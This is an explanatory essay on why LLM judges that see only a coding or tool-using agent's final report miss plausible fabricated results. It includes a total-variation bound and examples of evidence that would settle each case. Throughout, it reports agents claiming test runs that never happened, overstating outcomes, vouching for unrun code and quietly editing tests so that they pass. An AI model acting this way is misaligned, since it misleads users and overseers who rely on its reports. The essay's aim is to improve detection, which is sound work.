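# Why an LLM judge that cannot see the evidence misses plausible fabrications

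## What an LLM judge is shown and what it is asked to decide

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that reads what another system has written and reports whether it is acceptable. Developers use judges because people can't read fast enough. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) point out in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that a deployed system can produce as many outputs in seconds as a large expert-annotation project covers. Increasingly, the system under review is an agent, a language model that can also run commands, search files and query databases. An agent's answer contains claims about what it did, and many judges are shown only that answer.

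A coding agent that has just changed a program might finish with the sentence "I ran the test suite and all 212 tests passed." (A test suite is a collection of small checks, each of which tests one behaviour of the software.) The agent may have run the tests, seen the test program print "212 passed", and reported that figure. Or it may have edited two files, run nothing, and taken the number 212 from a file listing it had read earlier. In the second case, the sentence is a fabrication, meaning a claim presented as the result of a call, experiment or source that did not produce it.

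The ground truth is whether the agent ran the tests, which is easy to confuse with whether the tests would pass if someone ran them now. The second agent's edit may be correct, but its claim to have tested the edit is still false. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly distinguishes the transcript, which is the complete record of a run, from the outcome, which is the state the run leaves behind. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

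Current coding agents seem rarely to invent a test run outright, though the data are limited. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), the two agents whose tool calls were readable ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 task steps. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, compared final messages with command logs and counted three faults together: claiming that tests pass without running any, hiding a destructive command, and editing files while reporting almost nothing. Gemini CLI committed one of these in five of eighteen runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the fourteen configurations never did.

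Mismatches between report and record that are less clear-cut than the test-suite sentence are much more frequent. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports from real sessions and found that 162 of them (37.24%) contain at least one claim that the records contradict or fail to support. They also classified 339 claims from separate cases in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the problem. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated what the work achieved, 6.2% misreported the outcome of a check, and 3.8% misstated an action. One agent ran a code checker, kept only the summary line that counted the files, and reported "All clean", but a formatting error turned up later. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where the task was to build other agents, there were six unsupported reports on newly built agents,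 and in four of them the reporting agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

### The agent loop, and where the log comes from

A language model only produces text, and it cannot start a test run by itself. The software around it does that, and engineers call this software the harness or the runtime. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two work together in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent:

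1. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that starts the tests.
3. If the response is a request, the harness executes the call and appends the output, the tool result, to the prompt.
4. The harness queries the model again with the longer prompt. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat hundreds of times.
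5. When the model stops requesting calls and writes a message for the user, the turn ends. That message is the report.

The log takes shape in steps 2 and 3. In Bolin's example its entries come in pairs. One entry holds the name of the tool, the arguments and an identifier, and the other holds the same identifier and whatever the tool returned. The first history of the test-suite sentence leaves a pair with the test command on one side and "212 passed" on the other. The second history leaves no such pair. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, puts the order of events explicitly: the runtime performs the call, makes a record, stores it, and only then passes the output to the model. (In Basu's system the runtime also signs the record with a key that the model does not hold, which turns a log entry into a receipt.)

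The fabrication enters at step 5, when the model writes the final message. The model generates this message the same way it generated its earlier text, and nothing in the basic loop compares it with the entries above. The harness ends the turn when it receives the message, whatever the message contains. The number 212 may have come from a tool result or a file the agent read an hour ago, or the model may have made it up.

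An error can also enter earlier. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can process at once, and when a conversation approaches that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. An agent that writes its report at the end of a long run may therefore be working from a condensed version of its test results. The harness can still keep the originals, but the log then differs from the text given to the model.

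### What goes into a judge's prompt

To set up a judge, a developer writes a prompt with blanks in it. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) includes a complete example, with blanks for the instruction given to the judged system, the system's response, and a rubric, which describes what counts as good. The judge must write feedback and then a whole number from 0 to 4. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge uses one template to give a score from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", and another to say which of two responses is better. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents, includes a prompt that requires a verdict of TRUE or FALSE on whether a run completed its task.

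These prompts use different criteria, most of which don't concern whether the tests ran. "I ran the test suite and all 212 tests passed" is equally clear and helpful whether or not they did. Only "accuracy" depends on whether the claim is true, and the judge has nothing to check it against when the template includes only a question and a response.

The wording of the question affects what a judge catches, even when the judge can see the full record. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk and planted faults in correct runs. In 50 of these runs, the agent looked up the order a second time when it should have read the refund policy. A mid-sized model was given every step of each run. It flagged 6 of the 50 when told to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to, and all 50 when told to check each step.

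As for the material a developer puts in the blanks, five choices are common, and the test-suite sentence fares differently under each.

- With the answer alone, the judge has the sentence and its own general knowledge of software.
- With the question and the answer, it also learns what the user wanted. It can notice that the user asked for two fixes and got one.
- With a reference answer, an answer that the developer already knows to be acceptable, it can compare. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes the reference as a target for correctness, coverage and fidelity. But the natural reference here is a report from a run that went well, and the fabricated sentence would match it word for word.
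- With the source, the document or data behind the answer, a judge of summaries can look for contradictions. For a coding agent the nearest equivalent is the code itself. A judge that has the code could count the tests and catch an agent that claims 212 when the project has 190. The code does not record whether anyone ran them.
- With the full log, the judge can look for the test command and read what came back.

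Kumar and colleagues distinguish between blind and informed judges. A blind judge receives the output, and sometimes the question, but not the material or record that the output should agree with. An informed judge is the same judge with that material added. The model, rubric and sampling settings stay fixed, so any difference in the verdicts comes from the added material or from random variation between runs.

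In one of their cases, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and answered that the cost could not be determined from them. The blind judge found nothing wrong with this answer in any of three separate runs, which is understandable, since a careful system should decline to guess when information is missing. The informed judge, which also received the three passages, flagged the answer because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

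Whether a judge can see the evidence it needs depends on the claim it is checking. A judge given the source article can check a summary of that article. If it is instead given a coding agent's report, along with the question, a rubric, a reference answer and the whole codebase, it still cannot verify that the tests ran.

### Why judges so often get only the answer

LLM judges miss plausible fabrications partly because of their prompt templates. According to Kumar and colleagues, general-purpose judges receive the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a rubric or a reference, and the standard templates have no place for the tools that the system called. This format presumably comes from grading chatbots, whose answers had no log behind them. However, checks on systems that answer from retrieved documents usually include the passages, and *AJ-Bench* puts the whole trajectory into the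 prompt.

Some of it follows from sensible advice. Anthropic recommends grading what the agent produced over the path it took, because a test that insists on a fixed sequence of tool calls will fail agents that found a valid route nobody had thought of. This works well when "what the agent produced" means a file, or a reservation in a database. It works much less well when the product under review is the agent's own account of its work, since the path is exactly what that account describes. (The same guide tells developers to read transcripts regularly.)

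Logs are also large. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer through its screen, grading an entire run meant sending up to hundreds of screenshots, about 500 megabytes, in a single request. The developers got this to work only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. A text log is far smaller, but having a judge read hundreds of tool calls still costs money, while having it read a two-sentence report costs almost nothing.

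Sometimes the log is unavailable. Basu notes that when an autonomous agent carries out a multi-step web task, the user's own software may not control the agent's internal calls and so cannot record them. Human readers often choose not to read the log. Yang and colleagues describe developers who hand off a task, come back later, and accept or reject the work based on the report.

### Scoring a judge

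Measuring how well a judge catches fabrications requires two rates. The detection rate is the share of fabrications that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags. Suppose a developer has 200 reports and knows from the logs that 40 are fabricated and 160 are sound. The counts below are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Judge | Fabricated reports flagged (of 40) | Sound reports flagged (of 160) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
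|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 28 | 16 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Flags everything | 40 | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the detection rate $D$ and the share of sound outputs that the judge leaves alone, which is one minus the false-alarm rate $F$:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{D + (1 - F)}{2}$$

The judge that flags every report detects every fabrication but still scores 0.5, because it gets every sound report wrong. Any judge with $D = F$ also scores 0.5, including one that flags reports by tossing a coin, so 0.5 is chance level. A perfect judge scores 1. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute here because the judge that flags nothing gets 160 of 200 reports right and scores 80%, not far below the selective judge's 86%.

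Some judges flag almost every run. Mohammadi gave a small model, with 8 billion parameters, the full record of every step in 400 support-desk runs. The model flagged 397 of them, though only 300 contained a planted fault. Its detection rate was 0.990 and its false-alarm rate was 1.000, for a balanced accuracy of 0.495. On the popular F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision (the share of flags that are correct), it still reached a respectable-looking 0.852 because three quarters of the runs were faulty.

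Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a further reason to care about the gap between the two rates. If a share $x$ of an agent's reports are fabricated, a judge will flag a share

$$y = D\,x + F\,(1 - x)$$

of them, so a true difference $\Delta x$ between two agents shows up as $(D - F)\,\Delta x$. Say one agent fabricates 10% of its reports and another 30%. The selective judge flags 16% and 28%, which shrinks the difference but keeps the order. The judge that flags everything returns 100% for both, and a developer who relied on it could not tell the more honest agent from the other.

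Balanced accuracy gives fixed weights to the rates of missed fabrications and false alarms, regardless of how common fabrications are, so it doesn't show what share of a judge's flags will be correct. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on a set in which 8.3% of the outputs were violations. The judge they prefer has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 against 0.75, but only 32% of its flags were correct, compared with 41% for the other judge.

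## What counts as a fabrication, and which record would expose it

A fabrication is a claim that a call, an experiment or a source produced something it did not. In the test-suite example, the agent's claim about itself is false whether or not the code would pass.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) uses a version of this definition that a program can apply to thousands of logs. The program labels an answer fabricated if it reports values or a successful change to stored data when no call ran, or if it claims a change that never succeeded. That is narrower than the definition used here, which also covers an agent that makes a real call and attributes to it something it did not return.

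### Errors, lies, loose summaries and guesses

A factual error is a false statement about the world, whatever its source. Suppose an agent opens an outdated manual and correctly reports that the manual lists a limit of 100 requests a minute, when the limit is now 60. The agent has passed on a factual error without fabricating anything.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false, and points out that the belief is hard to establish. A model trained to claim the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the words as a reflex. One of the paper's test models told a lie that involved no fabrication. It wrote in its private reasoning that the user was female, then told the user it had no information about their gender, a false statement that does not credit any call or source.

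A model can also fabricate a result without any sign that it lied. Gurram examined 469 runs in which commercial models never got a tool call executed. In 462 of them, the model wrote the tool call and its final answer in the same response, and the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without making the call. When these answers reported a result, it was the one the model expected. Those results are fabrications, but nothing in the log shows that the model knew the call had not run. The harness was also partly at fault. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, issued tool calls in 61% of runs under that harness and in 93.5% under a different interface.

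Unfaithful summaries are harder to separate from fabrications. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, collected answers that models wrote after a real tool call and sorted the faults into four classes, which fall on both sides of the line:

- An answer that leaves out something the user needed is unfaithful, but everything it does report came from the tool.
- An answer that contradicts the tool is a fabrication if it credits the tool with the value. In one constructed example, a colour converter's output gives red as 95 and the answer gives it as 184.
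- An answer that adds background knowledge is a fabrication only if the agent presents the addition as something the tool returned.
- The remaining class covers actions that no available tool could perform. "I have booked your table" is a fabrication. "Would you like me to book a table?" is a false offer, since it does not report a result.

A guess labelled as a guess is none of these. "I haven't run the tests, but I expect all 212 to pass" may turn out wrong, and it still describes its own origin correctly. This means that a log alone can't identify a fabrication, because the verdict also depends on what the report discloses. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small coding agent tasks on which the tests could not all pass. Under a prompt that did not forbid editing the tests, a label built only from the record of the agent's actions marked nine of twelve runs as false claims to have finished. In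 all nine, the agent had edited the contradictory test and mentioned it in its report, in one case as having "fixed a typo in the regression test". (That is a generous description of the edit, but a reader does learn that the test changed.)

An agent can also label a claim as a guess and then state it as certain. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tested a rebuilt plugin against a mock client and reported that it "should start normally", then closed by assuring the user that startup would not hang. Startup hung on the user's next try. "Should" marked the first claim as a guess, but the closing assurance went beyond what the test had covered.

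### What makes a fabrication plausible

A fabrication is plausible if a real result could have produced the same text about as often as a fabrication would. Plausibility therefore depends on what real calls return and has little to do with how well the text reads. "212 passed" is plausible for a project with 212 tests and implausible for one with 190. Clumsy text such as "tests ok, 212" can still be plausible. A polished page of statistics can be implausible if it reports more digits than any instrument measures.

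Plausibility is always judged against a particular tool. Gurram's simulated weather service, for example, takes its readings from a random number generator, and the call's arguments determine the generator's output. A plausible temperature for Mumbai is therefore one that the generator often produces, regardless of the real city's climate.

### Six ways to misreport a tool

Basu sorts false claims about tool use into six types. The test set has 200 examples of each type, made by altering correct responses. The examples below mostly follow Basu's, in which a user asks an agent about emails from a colleague named Alice.

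| Type | What happened | What the agent reports | What exposes it in a complete log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated call | No search ran | "I searched your inbox and found a message from Alice." | No entry for a search |
| Wrong count | The search returned 3 emails | "Alice sent you 5 emails." | The number of results |
| Wrong fact | The email came from Alice | "Bob sent the update." | The sender field |
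| Inference stated as observation | Alice wrote about a deadline | "Alice's email says she is worried about the deadline." | The text of the email, which mentions no worry |
| False absence | The search returned 3 emails | "No emails matched." | A result count above zero |
| Source never fetched | The agent opened no web page | "Reuters expects interest rates to rise", with a link | No entry for fetching that page |

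In four of these types the call is real, so a judge that only confirms a search took place will pass them. Whether an inference counts as a fabrication also depends on its wording. "Alice seems worried" is a reading of the email that the user can accept or reject, while "Alice's email says she is worried" attributes words to Alice that she did not write.

Checks on claims of absence can fail in a way the table doesn't cover. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent about defects at a factory's bonding station. The agent made up an identifier for the station, the database returned no rows for it, and the agent reported excellent quality and no defects. A check that only confirms the query result was empty would pass this report. To catch the fabrication, a checker has to compare the identifier in the call with the list of stations that exist.

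### True of the world, or obtained as stated

Whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether the agent reports its origin accurately. A claim can be false even though it came from the source the agent gives, as with the outdated manual, while a lucky fabrication is a true claim with an invented origin. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which classifies errors in teams of agents, includes a related case in which the content may be right but comes from an agent whose role did not cover it.

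Gurram's data give a rough idea of how much the two standards differ. Of 1,040 runs, 49.4% passed a check that looked only for the right values in the answer, and 41.5% passed a stricter check that also required the right calls with the right arguments. About 80 runs therefore had the right values without all the right calls or arguments. Many of these may not be fabrications, because a run also fails the stricter check if the agent skipped one of several required calls and never claimed to have made it.

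*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) describes lucky answers in a different setting. Its agents answer multiple-choice questions by running PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. Some agents pick the right option although the correct value never appeared in anything they read, and the paper calls these answers unsupported. If one of these agents writes only "B", it has claimed nothing about where the answer came from, but adding "according to the simulation" makes the answer a lucky fabrication.

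Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, tested whether agents can also reach a right answer by picking it up from material they consult. They planted values in that material. In one set of tests, agents scored 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher when the planted value was correct than when it was a matched wrong one. An agent that picks up a planted answer and reports having calculated it would give a false account of its work even if the answer were correct.

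A fabricated result is a problem even when it happens to be correct. An agent that invents a temperature of 31 °C would have written 31 °C on a day when it was 24 °C, so the user has received a guess and will rely on it as a measurement. The problem is worse for test reports. Developers run tests because the code might fail them, and an invented pass reads the same whether or not the code would have failed.

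### Four hard cases

An agent can invent a temperature without ever calling the weather service. Gurram's check on answers allows an error of one degree, so a good guess can pass. Making the call afterwards to check makes matters worse, because the service then returns a figure that seems to confirm the report. A missing log entry exposes the fabrication, but it is good evidence only if every call leaves an entry. For this reason, the runtime in Basu's design creates exactly one receipt per call.

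A faulty tool can return a wrong value that the agent then reports accurately. Basu's receipts are still valid, since they certify only what the tool returned. Evaluations differ on whether to penalise the agent for the wrong result. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) instructs its judge not to penalise wrong tool data and to check only that the agent reported the data accurately. *When Tools Lie* (2026) corrupts a tool's output and scores the final answer to measure whether agents notice the error. The same run could pass one evaluation and fail the other, and both verdicts would be correct because the evaluations measure different things.

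Gurram created a subtler fault by changing one argument after the agent wrote its request but before the call ran, so that a request for London's weather became a query about Manchester. In 286 pairs of runs, this turned a right answer into a wrong one. In 157 of those pairs the agent never repeated the call correctly, and in 152 of these it had written the right arguments. The logs recorded both the arguments the agent wrote and those the software executed. A log with only the agent's request would have shown a correct query followed by Manchester's temperature.

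When an agent runs tests on the wrong version of the code, the log entry still looks right. For example, the agent runs the tests, sees "212 passed", edits one more file and then writes its report. The run was real, but it didn't test the code the user now has. Yang and colleagues found 12 claims of this kind among the 339 they classified. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version, and the new one had not started. To catch this, a judge needs a log that records versions, or at least the order of edits and tests. In *Truthgate*, the host software reruns the original tests on the final code, which shows whether that code passes even if the agent has edited the tests.

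The changed digit comes from Zhang and colleagues. In one run, PHREEQC wrote a pH of 2.751 in its main report and 2.75065 in a second file that the agent had requested. The agent opened only the second file, cut off the last digits instead of rounding, and answered 2.750. This looks like careless copying, and GPT-5.2 made the same slip in 26 of the 35 runs where it could lead to a wrong option. But if an agent writes that "PHREEQC gives a pH of 2.750", it attributes to the program a number that neither file supports, and the statement belongs with Basu's wrong facts. A reader of the answer can't tell whether the digit was miscopied or invented, but the same records would expose it in either case.

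### Which evidence settles which case

A reference answer helps only if it contains the value in dispute. In the benchmark that Gurram examined, the stored references were descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". A judge comparing an answer with such a reference would accept any temperature. None of the 356 non-empty references in the sample contained a value that wasn't already in the user's question.

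Logs also have to be interpreted. Yang and colleagues' automated detector flagged an agent's claim that installing packages had created a file, because the agent never checked that the file existed. Human annotators accepted the claim because the file had been absent beforehand, the installation had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. Of the 395 disputed claims they collected, 56 stayed unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work.

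In an independent re-run, someone other than the agent repeats the call. This works well with a program that always returns the same output for the same input. Zhang and colleagues reran 11,007 simulator calls and compared the output of the last call in each of 5,009 runs with the stored report. The two matched exactly in 4,971 runs, and in the rest they differed only in the order of lines. The re-runs also helped them distinguish an agent that had simulated the wrong thing from one that had the right value and misreported it. Re-running is less reliable with a live weather service, because the reading may have changed since the agent's call.

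The table assumes that the reference contains the relevant value, that the log is complete, and that the tool gives the same result when someone repeats the call. "Source" means the underlying data or document, obtained separately from the agent's call.

| Case | Reference answer | Source | Log | Independent re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temperature, wrong | Shows that the value is false | Shows that the value is false | **Settles it:** no call | Shows that the value is false |
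| Invented temperature, right by luck | Matches the report | Matches the report | **Settles it:** no call | Matches the report |
| Real call to a faulty tool | Shows that the value is false | Shows that the value is false | Confirms the call and the wrong value | Shows the fault only if a working tool is used |
| Real test run on an earlier version | Matches the report | The code holds no record of test runs | **Settles it** if it records versions or the order of edits | Shows whether the final code passes, not what the agent tested |
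| Real result with one digit changed | Shows the wrong digit | Shows the wrong digit | **Settles it:** the returned value differs | Shows the wrong digit |
| Empty result for an invented identifier | Shows that the absence is false | Shows that the absence is false | **Settles it** if someone checks the identifier | Empty again, unless someone corrects the identifier |
| Real web page cited but never opened | Matches the report | Matches the report | **Settles it:** no fetch | Matches the report |

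## Why a real and an invented result can produce the same report

Two coding agents each finish with the sentence "I ran the test suite and all 212 tests passed", but only one of them ran the tests. A blind judge gets the same words from both and has nothing else to go on. If it accepts the sentence, it is wrong about one agent, and if it flags the sentence, it is wrong about the other. The same reasoning extends from one pair of identical sentences to everything an agent might write, and it takes three premises:

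1. A blind judge's verdict depends only on the text it receives, its instructions and what it already knows.
2. Given those instructions and that knowledge, plausible fabrications produce nearly the same distribution of texts as real results do.
3. No procedure applied to a text can separate two origins better than their distributions of texts differ.

It follows that a blind judge performs near chance on plausible fabrications, however capable it is.

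A distribution of texts assigns a probability to every report that could appear. If real and invented results produce nearly the same distribution of reports, no procedure that sees only the report can tell them apart much better than chance. This is a theorem, and the possible improvement over chance depends on how much the two distributions differ. How closely fabrications resemble real results is an empirical matter that varies by task. If a developer lets the judge look things up, the argument no longer applies because the judge sees more than the report.

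### When a record can answer a question

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) examines whether the records that agents leave behind can support legal findings, such as whether protected data left a company's systems. It defines the all-or-nothing version of the problem, in which a record is enough to answer a yes-or-no question if some procedure can take the record and return the right answer in every case the question covers. No such procedure exists if two of those cases leave the same record but have different right answers.

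"Function" is used here in the mathematical sense, so the same input always gives the same output. Suppose the record is the agent's report and the question is "Did the agent run the tests?" The two agents submit identical reports, but the right answer is yes for one and no for the other. No function of the report can return both answers, so the question can't be answered from the report alone.

Longer records can fail in the same way. In one of Janssen's scenarios, an agent reads confidential documents about a deal, and a second agent in the same organisation sends messages to a trading desk. A log lists both actions as permitted, and it would look the same whether or not anything from the documents reached the desk. Janssen concludes that a record can be used to answer this kind of question only if it represents both the legal category of each event and the relation between events that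 the answer depends on. In a test report, the missing relation is the link between the sentence and a particular run.

Janssen claims only that these two features are necessary. A record can have both and still be incomplete or false. The criterion has also not been tested yet. In the proposed test, three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions, one from a bare log, one from a log with links between events, and one from a log with links and legal categories. If the panel with the bare log answered questions about relations as well as the panel with the fullest record, Janssen would count the criterion as false or trivial.

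Answerability is a demanding standard. A judge that caught nine in ten fabrications with few false alarms would be very useful but still wouldn't meet it. To find out how well an imperfect judge can do, we have to measure how much the distribution of reports of real results differs from the distribution of reports of invented ones.

### The bound and its proof

Let $P(x)$ be the probability that a fabrication produces the text $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that a real result does. An event $A$ is any set of texts, such as all reports that claim every test passed. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives the definition in a general form, which for a list of possible texts becomes

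$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

LLM judges answer with some randomness, so let $\varphi(x)$ be the probability, between 0 and 1, that the judge flags the text $x$. The detection rate $D$ is the sum of $\varphi(x)P(x)$ over all texts, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the sum of $\varphi(x)Q(x)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$D - F = \sum_x \varphi(x)\,[P(x) - Q(x)] \;\le \sum_{x:\,P(x) > Q(x)} [P(x) - Q(x)] = \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

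The inequality holds for two reasons. Texts that real results produce more often contribute negative terms, so leaving them out can only raise the sum, and $\varphi(x)$ is never more than 1. The final equality holds because the texts that fabrications produce more often make up the event on which $P$ exceeds $Q$ by the most. Balanced accuracy is $(D + 1 - F)/2$, and therefore

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}.$$

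The proof holds however the judge arrives at $\varphi$, whether the judge is a small model, a very large one or a committee of experts.

The bound is also tight, because a judge can reach it by flagging exactly those texts that fabrications produce more often than real results do. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, derive this for the related problem of telling AI-written text from human text, which uses the same mathematics. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, also studies that problem but starts from the judge's errors. If both origins are equally likely, the best possible judge picks the more likely origin for each text and is wrong whenever the text came from the other one. Its error rate is $(1 - \mathrm{TV})/2$, which is 1 minus the best balanced accuracy.

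When the distance is 0, the best judge does no better than a coin toss. A judge can avoid all errors only when the distance is 1, meaning that no text could come from both a real result and a fabrication. Janssen's definition counts only this second case as answerable.

Some judges return a score instead of a verdict, and the bound then applies at whatever cut-off the developer picks. Chakraborty and colleagues also use an upper limit on the area under the ROC curve, which covers all cut-offs together. This area is the probability that a random fabrication gets a more suspicious score than a random real report, counting ties as half. It is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \mathrm{TV}^2/2$, so with a total variation distance of 0.1 it can't exceed about 0.6.

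### The test-suite case in numbers

Suppose that agents that really run the tests report "all passed" 80% of the time, because code sometimes fails. Agents that invent a run report "all passed" 98% of the time, because an agent that makes up a result has little reason to make up a failure. Suppose also that the reports differ in nothing else. (The percentages are illustrative.)

| Report | Probability after a real run | Probability after an invented run | Difference |
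|---|---|---|---|
| All passed | 0.80 | 0.98 | +0.18 |
| Some failed | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.18 |

The total variation distance is 0.18, so the best possible balanced accuracy for a judge that reads only these reports is $(1 + 0.18)/2 = 0.59$. The judge that achieves it follows the rule in the proof and flags every report of "all passed", with a detection rate of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 0.80. No developer would want this judge, because it wrongly flags four out of five honest agents.

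The ceiling of 0.59 assumes that the reports differ in nothing else. Real reports also contain test names, running times and varied wording. Sorting texts into two groups can shrink the distance between two distributions but can't increase it, so these details could raise the ceiling, but only to the extent that invented details differ from real ones.

How much a developer learns from a report also depends on the base rate, the share of reports that are fabrications. If the agent fabricates 5% of its test reports, then out of 1,000 reports, 50 are fabricated and 950 are real.

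| Report | From real runs | From invented runs | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passed | 760 | 49 | 6.1% |
| Some failed | 190 | 1 | 0.5% |

A developer who reads "all passed" should therefore raise the probability of an invention from 5% to about 6%. Bayes' theorem gives the same figure directly:

$$\Pr(\text{invented} \mid \text{all passed}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.98}{0.05 \times 0.98 + 0.95 \times 0.80} \approx 0.061.$$

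The judge with the highest balanced accuracy would flag 809 of these reports, 49 of them correctly. A judge that flagged nothing would make 50 mistakes instead of 761, but it would catch none of the invented results.

Even a judge that can tell the two kinds of report apart can be wrong about most of the reports it flags if fabrications are rare. Schnell gives the example of an AI-text detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a balanced accuracy of 0.95. If 1% of the texts come from an AI, only about 16% of the detector's flags are correct. If half the texts do, 95% of its flags are correct.

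### How alike the two kinds of text have to be

Part of the second premise is true by definition, because a fabrication is plausible only if a real result could have produced the same text about as often as a fabrication would. The open question is what share of an agent's fabrications are plausible.

Suppose a share $s$ of the fabrications follows the distribution of real reports exactly, and the rest can always be recognised from the report alone. The distance between all fabrications and all real reports is then $1 - s$, and the best balanced accuracy is $1 - s/2$. With $s = 0.7$, a blind judge could score 0.65 by catching all the recognisable fabrications and none of the plausible ones. That is well above chance, and a developer who saw only this score might not realise that all the judge's misses were plausible fabrications.

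The similarity also depends on what real results look like. In a mature project where real runs pass 98% of the time, "all passed" is equally common in real and invented reports, and the example's distance of 0.18 shrinks to zero. In a half-finished project where only 30% of real runs pass, the distance is 0.68 and the ceiling rises to 0.84. Even if the agent, the judge and the wording of the reports are identical in both projects, the judge's score on one is a poor guide to its score on the other.

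Research on AI-text detectors provides a real example. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. When the experimenters had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. Several early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, but such wording is also common in second-language writing. Another team later built detectors for essays from a single standardised exam and reported near-perfect separation, with no sign of bias against non-native writers. Schnell sees no contradiction, because the two teams compared different pairs of distributions.

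Clues that set invented results apart, such as totals that do not add up, weaken the second premise for the tasks where they occur. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* points out that the designer of a detector can query an AI system to learn what its output looks like. Similarly, a developer who wants to know the distance between real and invented reports for a particular agent could ask it to invent test reports, collect real ones from logged runs, and compare the two sets. The comparison would be imperfect, since an agent that invents on request may write differently from one that invents unprompted.

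### What the judge knows and what it could find out

Under the first premise, the judge can have any amount of prior knowledge, which can be enough to catch a false claim about the world. If an agent writes that a search returned Sydney as the capital of Australia, a judge can flag the claim without seeing the search. Kumar and colleagues describe the judge's knowledge of the world as a second, partial and unreliable channel of information.

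The judge cannot have learned from training whether the agent ran the tests this afternoon, because its training ended before then. Its knowledge of what test reports usually look like does help it estimate how often a real run would produce this one. But the bound already assumes perfect knowledge of both distributions, so a better-informed judge can approach the bound but cannot exceed it.

Instructions to the judge don't remove the limit either. Warning it that agents often invent test results will probably make it flag more reports, but if the invented reports look like the real ones, it will flag more of both. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate rise together, and the gap between them still can't exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of real and invented reports.

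The premise fails once the judge can gather its own evidence, for example by opening the log or rerunning the tests. A judge that can question the agent still receives only text. Schnell compares detectors with the interrogator in Turing's imitation game, who can choose each question based on the previous answers. Each questioning strategy produces its own pair of distributions over complete conversations. The bound applies to each pair, and a good interrogator picks the strategy that makes the two distributions differ most.

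A judge might ask the agent which test took the longest. An agent that ran the suite may be able to copy the answer from its tool results, whereas one that ran nothing has to invent it. The question helps only if the invented answer is easier to recognise than the original fabrication. If the judge doesn't know how long the tests take, "the database migration test, at 14 seconds" may be as plausible as the original claim.

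### Larger judges, longer reasoning and panels

When a judge performs badly, developers tend to replace it with a larger model, let it reason for longer or add more judges. The data-processing inequality is the general reason why none of these can get past the limit. It covers any chain in which one quantity influences a third only through a second. Here the chain runs from what the agent did, $Z$, through the report, $X$, to the verdict, $V$, and the inequality is

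$$I(Z;V) \le I(Z;X).$$

$I$ stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the test-suite example, with 5% of reports invented, a developer starts with about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether the agent ran the tests. Reading the report removes about 0.01 bits, and a verdict computed from the report can't remove more than that.

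A larger model still computes $V$ from $X$. So does a model that writes ten pages of reasoning first, because the reasoning comes from the report, the instructions, the model's weights and chance. The reasoning may uncover an inconsistency that a quick reading missed, but there is none to find if the invented report contains no inconsistency that real reports lack.

Real judges can fall well short of the bound, which leaves room for these methods to help. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with what can be read from their internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. The gap is sometimes large, so a judge can hold information that its verdict does not reflect. But reading the activations gave no advantage on two held-out benchmarks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Grading a single agent report looks more like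 those two benchmarks than like comparing two answers.

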